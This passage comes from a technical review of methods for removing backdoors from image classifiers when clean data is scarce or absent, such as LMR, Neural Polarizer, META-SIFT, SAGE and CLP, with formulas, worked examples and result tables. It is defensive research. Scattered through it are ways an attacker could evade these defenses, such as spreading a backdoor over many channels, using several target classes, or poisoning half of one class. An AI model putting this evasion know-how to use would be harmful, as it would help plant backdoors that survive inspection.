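Shapley Pruning's CIFAR-10 result is much better than AWM's, but the two are hard to compare. Guan and colleagues tested only one attack on CIFAR-10 with one image per class, and they used a different network and enlarged the images to 96 by 96 pixels. Chai and Chen did not include Shapley Pruning in their comparison, and neither did Yang, Xu and colleagues in 2026.

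The method also depends on finding the right trigger and target class. Guan and colleagues found that triggers reconstructed from so few images had roughly the right location but the wrong shape and color. This did little harm in their tests, where using the real trigger instead improved accuracy by at most 1.3 points. Missing the target class is a greater danger, and Neural Cleanse often missed it in the earlier tests, even with 2,500 images.

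### Lowering the target class's score

Logit-Margin Repulsion (LMR), by Yang, Xu and colleagues, makes the classifier less likely to choose the target class on clean images, without reconstructing a trigger. A trigger then needs a stronger effect to make the classifier choose that class.

LMR first guesses the target class by unlearning. Like RNP, it trains the model to do badly on clean images, in this case a small batch, until accuracy is close to chance. The damaged model then tends to favor the target class. For each class c, LMR calculates

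s(c) = average over images of log p(c | x)

and picks the class with the highest value. In a classifier with three classes, the averages might be −1.6 for frog, −1.5 for truck and −0.6 for airplane. LMR would then treat airplane as the target.

Next, it fine-tunes the original model with three losses that use the logits z (the raw class scores). Here y is an image's correct class and c is the suspected target.

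- Selective cross-entropy (SCE) is the usual classification loss, but only for images outside class c.
- Directed suppression (DSC) is max(0, z_c − highest other score + 3), also only for images outside class c. It is zero once another class leads the target by at least 3.
- The conditional margin (CM) is max(0, highest wrong score − z_y + 0.5). It is zero once the correct class leads all others by at least 0.5.

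The total loss is SCE + DSC + 0.25 × CM. The table shows made-up scores for two frog photographs, with airplane as the target.

| Photograph | Frog score | Truck score | Airplane score | SCE | DSC | CM | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear frog, before training | 5.0 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 0.22 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.72 |
| Clear frog, after training | 5.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.07 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 |
| Blurry frog | 2.0 | 1.8 | −2.0 | 0.61 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.68 |

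The model already classifies the clear frog correctly, so ordinary cross-entropy changes it little. DSC adds a much larger loss because the airplane score is only 1.5 below the frog score. Before training, a trigger that adds 2.5 to the airplane score would raise it to 6.0, and the model would label the frog an airplane. After training, the same trigger would raise it to only 4.5, and the model would still label the image a frog. For the blurry frog, the airplane score is far behind but the truck score is too close, so CM pushes the frog and truck scores apart.

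This stage also makes the model worse at recognizing real airplanes. Before correcting that, LMR prunes the final layer, which has one weight for each combination of class and internal feature. It compares the airplane weights before and after the first stage. If they went from (0.2, 1.5, −0.3) to (0.1, 0.3, −0.4), the second changed by 1.2 and the others by 0.1, so LMR sets the second feature's weights to zero for every class. It also freezes them so later training cannot reconnect that feature to the target class. A brief round of ordinary fine-tuning on all the clean images then teaches the model to recognize airplanes again.

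The supplement to the paper gives a mathematical argument for this design. Yang, Xu and colleagues write v for the change that a trigger causes in the features entering the final layer. The target class then gains at most

(w_c − w_b) · v ≤ ‖w_c − w_b‖ × ‖v‖

on its strongest rival b, where w_c and w_b are the two classes' weights. If the rival's lead on every clean image is at least as large as the greatest possible gain, no trigger can close the gap.

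This is not a guarantee in practice, because the defender does not know v and has only a few images to train on. A lead of 3 also cannot explain the result by itself. In the backdoored model that Yang, Xu and colleagues plotted, the target class was about 6 to 8 behind on clean images, and the trigger still overcame that gap. LMR must therefore also weaken the trigger's effect, and their plots show that it does.

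### How well LMR works

Using nominally 1% clean data, though the exact amount is unclear, LMR lowered the average ASR of nine attacks on CIFAR-10 from 96.80% to 0.53%. Accuracy fell only from 95.55% to 95.03%. The highest remaining ASR was 1.12%, for the Dynamic attack. NAD and RNP barely affected DFST, which attacks internal features, but LMR reduced its ASR to 0.70%.

Robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that get the right label, was sometimes much lower than clean accuracy. On a vision transformer, a different type of network from those in the earlier tests, LMR reduced the Blend attack's ASR from 100% to 0.91% and kept 94.00% clean accuracy, but robust accuracy was only 67.58%.

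Yang, Xu and colleagues tested smaller clean sets on two attacks, BadNets and LIRA. With ten images, the ASR was still about 0.5% for both. They report accuracy at that size only in a graph and say it improves as the set grows. The 95.03% figure comes from the larger set, so it does not measure how much accuracy LMR loses with one image per class.

The backdoors in these tests may also have been easier to remove than most, because Yang, Xu and colleagues added them to models that were already accurate. In *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025) trained their models on poisoned data from the start. They tested RNP on the same type of network and dataset, with the same 10% poisoning rate. On the six attacks in both studies, RNP left an average ASR of 63% in their tests with 2,500 clean images, but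 only 3% in the LMR paper with at most 500. Different settings for RNP may also have contributed. Either way, LMR's 0.53% is not a reliable forecast for other backdoored models.

An ablation with 300 clean images gives some idea of what each loss contributes. It used a low learning rate, so that ordinary fine-tuning would leave the backdoor in place, and a margin of 10 instead of 3 in the full version.

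| Losses | ASR on CIFAR-10 (ResNet-18) | ASR on part of ImageNet (vision transformer) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 92.70% | 93.09% |
| SCE and DSC, margin 2 | 42.77% | 21.36% |
| SCE and DSC, margin 10 | 4.84% | 3.36% |
| SCE and CM | 9.83% | 64.91% |
| All three, margin 10 | 0.69% | 0.91% |

DSC worked on both networks when the margin was large enough. CM worked much better on ResNet-18 than on the transformer. In these conditions the default margin of 3 would probably have been too small for DSC alone, since a margin of 5 still left the ASR at 35.97% on CIFAR-10.

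LMR can also remove backdoors that stay inactive until someone compresses the model, for example by storing its weights with fewer digits or pruning it. For one backdoor that pruning activates, LMR cut the ASR after pruning from 99.99% to 1.54%. The repair, which used about 1,000 clean images, reduced accuracy more in this case, from 90.93% to 84.65% for the unpruned ResNet-18.

### Training a single added layer

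A defender can also leave the backdoored network unchanged and add a layer that filters out the trigger's effect. *Neural Polarizer* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues) inserts such a layer near the end of the network. The layer mixes the channels linearly at each position in the image, then rescales them. It initially passes everything through unchanged. In ResNet-18 it has roughly 260,000 weights, about 2% of the network's total, so it should need less data to train.

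For each clean image, the method takes the most likely wrong class as a guess at the attacker's target. It finds a small change that pushes the image toward that class, then trains the added layer so that the network still gives the correct label. A separate loss on unaltered images protects clean accuracy.

The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 as ASR followed by clean accuracy. SSBA is an attack whose trigger differs from image to image.

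| Clean images | BadNets | SSBA | LF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.38% / 87.58% | 0.43% / 90.48% | 0.99% / 90.21% |
| 250 | 0.27% / 87.80% | 10.03% / 90.80% | 0.50% / 89.28% |
| 50 | 0.20% / 86.91% | 8.97% / 89.48% | 10.83% / 88.18% |

With 50 images, accuracy stayed close to its level with 500, but about 10% of SSBA and LF attacks still succeeded. With ANP and the same number of images, about 20% did.

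Zhu, Wei and colleagues later found that the method can fail, or give an unstable attack success rate during training, when it guesses the wrong target class. Their follow-up, *Class-Conditional Neural Polarizer* (2025), uses the backdoored model's own prediction as the guess, because that prediction is the target class when an attack succeeds. The backdoored model classifies each input first, and the added layer uses that prediction to decide what to filter out.

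Two efficient versions of the defense were tested against seven attacks, with clean sets as small as 50 images, or 0.1% of the training data. With 50 images, one version had an average attack success rate of 1.16% and an accuracy of 86.07%, while the other had 3.46% and 88.88%. With 2,500 images, both were close to 92% accurate. The 50-image results are good for five images per class, but they don't show how either version would do with one.

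### Attacks with several target classes

Shapley Pruning and LMR both need to identify a target class. If LMR picks the wrong one, it makes the model less likely to predict a harmless class and may leave the backdoor in place. LMR always picked the right class in tests covering five combinations of network and dataset. The tests on CIFAR-10 and the ImageNet subset used each class as the target in turn, but each model had only one target.

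An attacker can choose several target classes. In an all-to-all attack, the trigger makes the model give each class a different wrong label, for example labeling frogs as horses and horses as ships. Suppressing a single class would leave most of these links between the trigger and the wrong labels intact.

The detection step in Iwahana and colleagues' defense depends strongly on the backdoor having one target class. For each class, it calculates the smallest change in the network's last internal layer that would move every clean image into that class. It then compares each result with the average, in standard deviations. On CIFAR-10, it treats a class as the target if its result is more than 2.0 standard deviations below the average.

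This test works when only one of ten classes is a target, and in the reported experiments the real target scored between −2.35 and −2.92. But two equally small values among ten raise the standard deviation so much that neither can score below −2.0, however small they are. An attacker with two equally easy targets would therefore evade the test.

The cutoff also depends on the dataset. Iwahana and colleagues use −3.5 for Tiny ImageNet, where the lowest class score in a model without a backdoor was −2.45. With the CIFAR-10 cutoff, the defender would have wrongly flagged that model as backdoored.

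AWM and Neural Polarizer do not assume a single target class. Chai and Chen tested AWM with ten images on an all-to-all version of WaNet. The ASR fell from 84.25% to 9.73% on ShuffleNet and from 92.72% to 13.38% on MobileNet, but accuracy also fell by about 13 to 14 points on both. Neural Polarizer reduced the ASR of four all-to-all attacks to between 1.29% and 6.24%, but the clean set it used was not very small.

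### Larger models and prepared attackers

All of these defenses were tested on image classifiers with few classes or small images. LMR's high-resolution tests used only 12 ImageNet classes, and its Tiny ImageNet tests used 100 of the 200 classes. On the full ImageNet-1K, the repaired model would have to distinguish 1,000 classes with a single clean image of each.

The attackers in most of these tests also didn't know about the defense. Chai and Chen leave open whether an attacker who knows how AWM works could get around it. An attacker who expects LMR could try to make the unlearned model favor a harmless class. One who expects Shapley Pruning could try to spread the backdoor over many neurons, so that removing 1% of neurons is not enough.

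Zhu and colleagues tested Neural Polarizer against attackers who prepared for it. These attackers trained the backdoored model to resist small changes to its inputs, which should make the trigger harder to imitate. With the standard 2,500 clean images (250 per class), Neural Polarizer still lowered the ASR of four attacks to between 3.92% and 5.22%, while I-BAU left it between 24.54% and 94.30%. This is encouraging, but the test doesn't show whether Neural Polarizer would resist these attackers with only one image per class.

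## Can other data stand in for the missing clean examples?

Several kinds of data can replace trusted training examples, including images from other sources, images without labels, and subsets selected from the poisoned training data. Each fails against some attacks. Most of them make clean data easier to obtain but don't reduce how much a defense needs. The tests typically used 500 to 20,000 images. The exception is a method that works with 22 verified examples, two of which are known poisons.

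A defender who received a finished model can only use outside images, while one who trains the model can also search the training set for clean examples.

### Images from other sources

Wei and colleagues tested how the origin of the clean set affects purification. They ran seven defenses against seven attacks that poisoned 10% of the training data, and gave each defense a clean set equal to 5% of that data. They compared five kinds of images:

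- Seen images come from the training set itself.
- Reserved images come from the same dataset, but the model did not train on them.
- Brightness-shifted images have a change in lighting that was absent from training.
- Synthetic images come from separate generative models. (A later section covers images generated from the suspect model itself.)
- External images, used only for CIFAR-10, are ImageNet photographs shrunk to the same size.

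Seen images preserved clean accuracy best with every defense. Unseen images sometimes removed the backdoor more completely, for example when the defender fine-tuned a model with the Blended backdoor. Wei and colleagues suggest that unseen images push the weights further from their backdoored starting point, which fits the earlier evidence that fine-tuning fails when the weights stay close to it. But where seen images already worked well, switching to unseen ones sometimes lowered the attack success rate (ASR) and sometimes raised it.

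The table shows clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 after each of six defenses against BadNets. FT-SAM and FST are versions of fine-tuning that move the weights further than usual. The last column adds Guided Input Calibration (GIC), a correction explained below.

| Defense | Reserved | Brightness-shifted | Synthetic | External | External with GIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANP | 89.03% | 86.91% | 88.44% | 82.74% | 86.48% |
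| Neural Polarizer | 87.85% | 87.58% | 87.30% | 84.33% | 86.06% |
| Fine-tuning | 88.72% | 88.23% | 86.19% | 76.42% | 85.06% |
| FT-SAM | 90.20% | 89.72% | 87.82% | 79.66% | 86.99% |
| FST | 86.53% | 86.31% | 85.04% | 77.55% | 84.35% |
| SAU | 86.79% | 87.58% | 88.50% | 79.87% | 83.98% |

The attack success rate (ASR) was below 3.3% in every case, so the choice of images mattered only for accuracy. Compared with reserved images, synthetic images lowered accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points, and SAU was more accurate with them. External images lowered accuracy by 12.3 points for fine-tuning and 3.5 for Neural Polarizer. Fine-tuning probably lost more because it can change every weight, while Neural Polarizer trains only one added layer.

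Wei and colleagues kept the set at 5%, so their results do not show how well a few dozen external images would work. A smaller set would probably increase the accuracy loss, because the images would be too few as well as the wrong kind.

### Guided Input Calibration

Wei and colleagues' remedy is to adjust the outside images so that the suspect model recognizes them more easily. Guided Input Calibration looks for a transformation g that solves

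min over g: sum of L(f(g(x)), y), with ‖g(x) − x‖ ≤ δ

Here f is the suspect model, L is the classification loss, y is the image's correct label, and δ limits how much the image can change. In the experiments, g adds a small pattern to each image, changing no pixel value by more than 0.1. For an outside photograph of a frog, 100 small updates to the pixels might raise the model's probability for "frog" from 60% to 99%. The defender then runs an ordinary defense on the adjusted images.

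With external images, calibration raised accuracy by 1.7 to 8.6 points in the BadNets tests, recovering roughly half to three quarters of the accuracy each defense had lost by using external images instead of reserved ones. The ASR sometimes rose, but by less than one point. For FT-SAM against Blended, accuracy rose from 80.45% to 88.71%, while the ASR stayed at about 10%.

Calibration helped less on Tiny ImageNet, a harder task. With synthetic images, FT-SAM's accuracy on clean images was 15% to 22% across three attacks, and calibration raised it to only 40% to 45%.

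Because the method relies on a backdoored model, it also risks adding the trigger to images from the target class. The trigger would easily increase the model's confidence in the correct label for those images. Wei and colleagues limit the size of the change for this reason and report that the adjusted images did not look like poisoned ones, even for attacks with subtle triggers.

Their mathematical argument does not remove this risk. It considers a simplified model with two classes, and an adjusted image and a training image that both receive the same probability p. The squared distance between their internal features is at most

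4M² − (4 / ‖W‖²) × (log((1 − p) / p))²

where M is the greatest length a feature vector can have and W is the weights of the final layer. At p = 0.5 the logarithm is zero, so the bound is 4M², which is the largest distance possible anyway. As the model becomes more confident, the bound shrinks and the adjusted image must lie closer to the training image. But the training set includes the attacker's images, which the model also classifies with confidence. Similarity to the training data is therefore no proof that an adjusted image is clean.

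### Images without labels

Calibration and most of the defenses above need a correct label for every image. The distillation method by Pang and colleagues can use unlabeled images because its partly randomized student learns to match the suspect model's output probabilities. The images also do not have to belong to the model's classes. CIFAR-10 has no fox class, for example, but the suspect model might give a photograph of a fox a 60% probability of being a dog and 30% of being a deer, and the student can learn from those probabilities.

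Pang and colleagues tested substitute data on CIFAR-10 models, using 2,500 road sign images from GTSRB, 2,500 photographs from Tiny ImageNet, and a more varied set of 20,000 photographs from 1,000 ImageNet classes. Before the defense, the average attack success rate was 97.18% and clean accuracy was 92.74%.

| ASR after distillation | CIFAR-10 images | Road signs | Tiny ImageNet | 1,000-class set |
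|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 3.00% | 11.30% | 4.47% | 3.03% |
| Blended (faint noise) | 4.90% | 6.68% | 61.75% | 11.87% |
| Input-aware (varies with the image) | 1.96% | 1.62% | 1.52% | 1.52% |
| Clean Label | 1.81% | 3.49% | 1.95% | 1.46% |
| SIG (faint stripes) | 0.91% | 0.98% | 14.58% | 17.79% |
| WaNet (warps the image) | 9.86% | 83.89% | 7.62% | 22.60% |
| Average | 3.74% | 17.99% | 15.32% | 9.71% |
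| Average clean accuracy | 91.59% | 82.59% | 91.06% | 91.99% |

The two photograph sets preserved accuracy about as well as real CIFAR-10 images, while road signs lowered it by about ten points. But with each outside set, at least one backdoor still partly worked. Pang and colleagues think the simple circles and triangles of road signs activate the WaNet backdoor, and that some internet photographs contain light noise similar to the Blended, SIG and WaNet triggers. If an image activates the backdoor, the suspect model gives the target class a high probability, and the student learns to do the same.

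This may also explain why more images did not always help. As Pang and colleagues increased the number of outside photographs from 500 to 5,000, the ASR rose for Blended, SIG and WaNet. Variety was more useful, since with the total fixed at 2,000 photographs, the ASR tended to fall as they were drawn from more classes.

*BDFirewall* (2025) cleans each input before the classifier receives it. Training its cleaning models on CIFAR-100 instead of CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy by an average of 5.31% across 11 attacks and raised the ASR by 1.14%. The ASR rose most for Blended, SIG and LF, so this defense also had difficulty with faint triggers that cover the whole image.

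The suspect model's class probabilities are more useful than its top prediction alone, especially for unfamiliar images. When Pang and colleagues trained the student only on the top prediction, accuracy fell from 91.06% to 88.77% with Tiny ImageNet photographs. With CIFAR-10 images it fell by only 1.1 points, because the top prediction for those images is usually the correct label.

Heavy poisoning can make distillation less effective. With CIFAR-10 images, distillation reduced the ASR of BadNets to 3.0% when the attacker had poisoned 10% of the training data, but only to 19.3% when the attacker had poisoned 20%. Pang and colleagues suggest that heavy poisoning biases the model toward the target class even on clean images, and that the student inherits this bias. Earlier sections showed the opposite for fine-tuning, which undid heavier poisoning more easily.

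Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* that even distillation on clean data did not remove backdoors tied to patterns already common in clean images, and the attack success rate (ASR) was still above 94% afterward.

### Selecting a clean subset with META-SIFT

A defender who has the poisoned training set usually has thousands of clean examples but does not know which ones they are. Zeng and colleagues designed META-SIFT to find some of them. They assumed that poisoned images differ from clean ones in their features or labels, so a model trained only on the clean images should do badly on the poisoned ones.

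Suppose the airplane class contains ordinary airplanes and a few frogs that carry a patch and the label "airplane". A model trained without the patched frogs might give one of them a 1% probability of being an airplane, for a loss of 4.6. If training leaves out an ordinary airplane, the model might still give it a 90% probability, for a loss of 0.1. The split that excludes the frogs therefore has the highest loss on the excluded images.

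META-SIFT states this as an optimization problem with two levels, where B is the part of the data used for training:

max over B: sum of L(θ(B), z) over the images z outside B

θ(B) = the weights that minimize the sum of L(θ, z) over the images z in B

B must contain at least half of the data, with the same number of images from each class. If B could be smaller, the clean images could end up outside it, because a model trained only on poisoned images would do badly on them.

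Trying every possible split would take far too long, so META-SIFT gives each image a weight between zero and one instead. A small network with 100 nodes calculates the weight from the image's loss. After one pass through the data with all weights equal, META-SIFT makes a second pass and repeats three steps for each batch:

1. It updates the classifier on a trial basis, using the current weights.
2. It adjusts the weight network so that the updated classifier has a higher loss on images with low weights.
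3. It discards the trial update and updates the classifier with the new weights.

To reduce the effect of chance, META-SIFT trains five such pairs of networks. It also crops, rotates, flips and blurs the images at random before weighting them, because a clean image should keep a high weight after these changes. It then averages the five weights and selects the highest-ranked images in each class. This takes about 500 seconds for CIFAR-10. Several older selection methods first need to train a full model, which took about 5,400 seconds on the same task.

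When Zeng and colleagues selected 1,000 images, none were poisoned in any of the main tests. Those tests covered up to 12 attacks on each of CIFAR-10, GTSRB, a face dataset, and three ten-class subsets of ImageNet. The result held on CIFAR-10 when they poisoned as little as 1% or as much as 40% of the target class.

The selected images also worked well in the defenses that contamination had disabled. With 1,000 of them, I-BAU lowered the ASR of BadNets on GTSRB to 10.65% and Neural Cleanse lowered it to 16.42%, both about two percentage points lower than with the known clean set in the contamination tests. Zeng and colleagues suspect that META-SIFT does slightly better because it picks typical, consistent images, which help a defense reconstruct the trigger more accurately.

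### Where META-SIFT stops working

META-SIFT's ranking is reliable only near the top. On GTSRB, precision stayed high when selecting up to about 2,000 images (5% of the data) against Narcissus, a clean-label attack, and up to about 4,000 against an attack that only changed labels. Han and colleagues used the ranking to remove the 1,000 lowest-ranked CIFAR-10 images, but these included at most 105 of the 500 poisoned images on average. META-SIFT is therefore much better at choosing a small clean set than at cleaning a whole dataset.

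The method also assumes that poisoned images are a minority in each class. When Zeng and colleagues poisoned half of the target class, the selection contained 35% to 63% as much poison as a random one, depending on the attack. For Narcissus, that is about 29 poisoned images among 1,000, more than three times the number that disabled I-BAU.

Zeng and colleagues consider such attacks impractical, noting that poisoning half the training data of CLIP, a large model that links images to text, would require control of 200 million image–text pairs. But the limit applies to each class separately, so an attacker only needs to poison 5% of CIFAR-10 to reach half of one class. Pang and colleagues' clean-label attacks poisoned 80% of the target class, and at that level META-SIFT would probably select mostly poisoned samples from that class.

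If an attack caused no difference between poisoned and clean images, META-SIFT could not use the loss to separate them and would do no better than chance. Zeng and colleagues approximated this case by altering the poisoned images until a model trained on clean data classified them with almost no loss. The altered images received higher weights than before, but all 1,000 images that META-SIFT selected were still clean.

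This is good evidence for BadNets, whose ASR was still 88.92% after the alteration. It is weak evidence for Narcissus, because the alteration had already ruined that attack, cutting its ASR from 100% to 5.78%. Zeng and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could evade META-SIFT while keeping a clean-label backdoor working.

### Selecting clean examples for a pre-trained model

Many developers download a pre-trained network and train only a few new layers on top of it. *Secure Transfer Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that poisoned images are harder to detect in this case because the fixed network mixes their features with those of clean images. In its tests, a detector called Confusion Training found none of the BadNets poisons, even with 1,000 clean CIFAR-10 images. Another detector, ASSET, found 32% of them.

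Their own method starts by selecting a small seed set from the untrusted data. It groups the images of each class by the activity they produce in several layers of the network and keeps only those that fall into the largest group in every layer. It then ranks these images by how consistent their nearest neighbors are from layer to layer. A patched frog labeled "airplane" might be close to frogs in an early layer and to airplanes in a later one, so it would rank low.

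Zhang, Zhou and colleagues selected 1% of each class, or 50 images per class for CIFAR-10. The selection was completely clean in 212 of 225 tests across five datasets, with 10% to 30% of the target class poisoned. Contamination was somewhat more common for SVHN, a dataset of house numbers in which stray digits often appear next to the labeled one.

The defender can then expand the seed set. The method trains the new layers on the untrusted data while also training them to misclassify the seed images. This reduces the classifier's ability to recognize clean images in general, so the images with the highest loss are almost certainly clean. The method adds them to the seed set and repeats the process until the set contains 10% of the data. Like META-SIFT, it assumes that most images in each class are clean, and a poisoned seed image could cause it to add the wrong images.

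Two other methods select clean data without a trusted reference set. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) uses CLIP to split off a clean subset, which defenses such as Fine-Pruning, ANP and I-BAU can then use. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026) tracks how informative each example is during training and selects a subset that emphasizes the main task over the backdoor.

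### Adding a few verified poisons

SAGE, by Han and colleagues, needs only the 22 verified CIFAR-10 images described earlier, because it compares each training image with known poisons as well as clean examples.

So few examples cannot train a classifier, so SAGE learns to measure similarity on a separate dataset, CIFAR-100. It trains a network to turn each image into 256 numbers, placing images of the same class close together. The network then stays fixed while SAGE gives each training image the score

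score = Σⱼ exp(τ × sⱼ) × gⱼ / Σⱼ exp(τ × sⱼ)

Here sⱼ is the image's cosine similarity to verified example j, and gⱼ is 1 if that example is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. The scale τ controls how strongly the closest examples dominate. SAGE removes an image if its score is at least 0.5.

The table works through two made-up frog images with τ = 13. Both verified poisons are also frogs.

| Verified examples | Suspicious frog: similarity | Weight of each example | Ordinary frog: similarity | Weight of each example |
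|---|---|---|---|---|
| First poison | 0.8 | 32,860 | 0.6 | 2,441 |
| Second poison | 0.7 | 8,955 | 0.5 | 665 |
| Two clean frogs | 0.6 | 2,441 | 0.7 | 8,955 |
| 18 clean images of other classes | 0.1 | 4 | 0.1 | 4 |

For the suspicious frog, the poisons contribute about 41,800 of a total weight of 46,800, so its score is 0.89 and SAGE removes it. SAGE keeps the ordinary frog, which scores 0.15.

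The example also shows why the clean images must cover every class. If the verified set had 20 clean images but no frogs, the ordinary frog would resemble only the two poisons. Its score would rise to 0.98, and SAGE would remove it. In Han and colleagues' experiments, SAGE wrongly removed about 180 to 220 images when the clean examples were spread evenly over the classes, and about 1,500 to 2,200 when they were drawn at random. With balanced examples, two verified poisons were enough to find most of the others, while random selection required about five. The spread over classes mattered more than the number of examples, but tasks with more classes need more clean images to cover them all. At two images per class, Tiny ImageNet would need 400.

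The result also depends on the scale τ, for which Han and colleagues report a learned value of about 13 in one table and 3.5 in another, apparently for the same settings. At 3.5, the 20 clean examples would outweigh the two poisons, and the suspicious frog would score only 0.40 and stay in the training set.

### How well SAGE works

Han and colleagues first tested SAGE on three poisoning attacks that are not backdoors because they have no trigger. These attacks alter training images so that the model misclassifies one particular test image. Each attack used 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images and was run at three strengths. In all nine settings, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images on average. It removed between 1.5% and 2.0% of the training data, and between a third and a half of the removed images were clean. The attacks then succeeded in at most one of 20 trials.

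EPIC, which uses no verified examples, also held the attack to at most one success in 20 trials in six of the nine settings. But it removed about 9,200 to 20,200 images in those six, while SAGE never removed more than about 1,000.

SAGE was less effective against backdoors. The table shows its results on four clean-label attacks that poisoned 10% of the target class. In the three Wicked attacks, the attacker selects which images to poison rather than picking them at random.

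| Attack | ASR before | ASR after SAGE | Accuracy before | Accuracy after SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.20% | 13.10% | 95.21% | 92.81% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 89.70% | 27.20% | 94.67% | 94.94% |
| Wicked-SIG | 93.72% | 34.00% | 94.51% | 94.01% |
| Wicked-Blended | 93.83% | 46.20% | 94.71% | 94.67% |

The backdoors still worked between 13% and 46% of the time, so a defender would need another method to finish repairing the model. Some detectors did better on Narcissus, including Confusion Training, which left an attack success rate (ASR) of 9.87% at 91.49% accuracy. On the three Wicked attacks, only the detector FLARE had a lower ASR than SAGE, and it removed so much data that accuracy fell to between 46% and 55%.

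Against an attack without a trigger on Tiny ImageNet, SAGE found only 126 of 250 poisons. The attack's success rate fell from 30% to 10%, but that was a drop from six successes to two in 20 trials. The similarity network may also work less well on other kinds of data, such as medical scans, because it learned from ordinary photographs.

SAGE relies on poisoned images resembling one another. An attacker could make them more varied, so that the two known poisoned images reveal little about the rest. Han and colleagues expect this to make each poisoned image less effective, but they have not tested whether the attack would still work.

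## Can a backdoor be removed with no clean data at all?

Several defenses have removed backdoors from image classifiers without any trusted clean examples. They rely instead on an assumption about backdoors, for example that triggers are small or that networks learn poisoned examples faster than clean ones. An attack that breaks the assumption may survive the defense.

Without clean data, a defender's options depend on what else they have. Someone who receives a trained model may have only the model, while a trainer has the poisoned training set. Someone who runs a deployed model also sees the inputs users send.

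### With only the model: pruning sensitive channels

Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022) introduced channel Lipschitzness pruning (CLP) in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*. CLP uses only the network's weights. A trigger changes the image slightly but the output a lot, so they assume the channels carrying the backdoor are unusually sensitive to small changes in the input. CLP estimates each channel's sensitivity and removes the outliers.

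The measure of sensitivity is the Lipschitz constant, the largest possible ratio between a change in a channel's output and the change in the image that caused it. CLP uses an upper bound on this constant. For channel k in layer l, the bound is

Lₖ ≤ ‖wₖ‖ × σ(W₁) × σ(W₂) × … × σ(Wₗ₋₁)

Here wₖ is the vector of the channel's incoming weights, and σ(Wᵢ) is the largest factor by which layer i can stretch its input. If two earlier layers have factors of 2 and 1.5 and the channel's weights have a norm of 3, the bound is 9. A trigger that moves the image by a distance of 0.5 can then change the channel's output by at most 4.5.

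All channels in a layer share the same earlier layers, so CLP only has to compare the values of ‖wₖ‖ within each layer. It removes a channel if its value is above

cutoff = mean + u × s

where the mean and standard deviation s come from all the channels in that layer. Zheng and colleagues set u to 3 for CIFAR-10.

Suppose a layer has 20 channels, ten with a value of 0.8, nine with 1.2 and one with 3.0. The mean is 1.09 and the standard deviation is 0.48, so the cutoff is 2.53 and CLP removes the channel at 3.0. If one of the channels at 1.2 also had a value of 3.0, the cutoff would rise to 3.09 and CLP would keep both. With u = 3, the rule cannot flag a group of equally sensitive channels that makes up a tenth or more of its layer. In ResNet-18, whose layers have 64 to 512 channels, an attacker would have to spread the backdoor over at least seven channels to exploit this.

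Zheng and colleagues checked the assumption by adding a BadNets trigger to test images and measuring how much each channel's output changed. The channels that changed most tended to have unusually high bounds.

They then tested CLP on ResNet-18 against seven attacks on each of two datasets. On CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate (ASR) fell from 98.72% to 2.81% and clean accuracy from 94.03% to 93.36%. On Tiny ImageNet, the ASR fell from 97.47% to 1.89% and accuracy from 63.43% to 62.39%. CLP does not need to guess a target class, and it lowered the ASR of an all-to-all attack on CIFAR-10 from 93.89% to 1.06%. The calculation took less than three seconds on an ordinary processor.

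In the same CIFAR-10 tests, NAD left an average ASR of 4.30% and ANP left 18.23%, although both had 500 clean images. That comparison is uncertain because the results table gives NAD and ANP identical figures for three of the seven attacks, which suggests a copying error.

### How well CLP holds up elsewhere

Wei and colleagues caution that data-free defenses reach their limits on diverse models and against stronger attacks. The evidence on CLP supports them.

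The best value of u depends on the network and the dataset. Zheng and colleagues used 5 instead of 3 for Tiny ImageNet. For VGG-16, they found the best value was about 9, which did not work on the other networks. They recommend values between 3 and 4 as a compromise. A defender with no clean data cannot measure accuracy after pruning and so cannot tell whether the chosen value removed too many channels.

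In *Mellivora Capensis*, Pu, Chen and colleagues (2024) later tested CLP on ResNet-18 as a baseline for their own method. They used a cutoff of three standard deviations and added ten epochs of repair training. The table shows the ASR and clean accuracy after CLP on CIFAR-10 for the attacks that both papers tested.

| Attack | Zheng and colleagues | Pu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.38% / 93.46% | 0.55% / 34.18% |
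| Blended | 1.90% / 94.07% | 3.52% / 51.00% |
| WaNet | 0.56% / 94.06% | 78.02% / 12.75% |

Across the five attacks in the later test, average accuracy fell from 87.12% to 32.57%, and the attacks still succeeded 30.81% of the time on average. The striped SIG trigger, which Zheng and colleagues did not include, worked 71.97% of the time. On Tiny ImageNet, average accuracy fell from 38.79% to 9.07%, and the attacks succeeded 51.90% of the time on average.

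Part of this gap may come from how Pu and colleagues trained and repaired their models. Repair training should raise accuracy, and their networks were less accurate than Zheng and colleagues' even before the defense. But ordinary fine-tuning kept accuracy at 83.94% in the same CIFAR-10 comparison, so the models alone don't explain the gap. At the least, CLP's original results do not carry over reliably to models other people train.

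*Mitigating Backdoors within Deep Neural Networks in Data-limited Configuration* (2023) considers data crucial for revealing a backdoor and objects that CLP ignores it. A channel can have large weights because of a backdoor or because normal classification needs it, and the weights alone do not show which.

### With only the model: distilling from generated images

A defender can also generate images and use them for distillation. In data-free holistic backdoor erasing (DHBE; Yan, Li and colleagues, 2023), the backdoored model is the teacher and the student starts as a copy of it. Two small networks supply the training inputs. One generates images on which the teacher's and student's outputs differ, and the other generates patches that strongly change the student's output.

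For a generated image x and a generated patch p, the student minimizes

loss = ‖T(x) − S(x)‖₁ + λ × ‖S(x) − S(x + p)‖₁

Here T and S are the class scores of the teacher and the student, ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences, and λ is 0.1. The first term keeps the student close to the teacher, and the second trains the student to ignore the patch.

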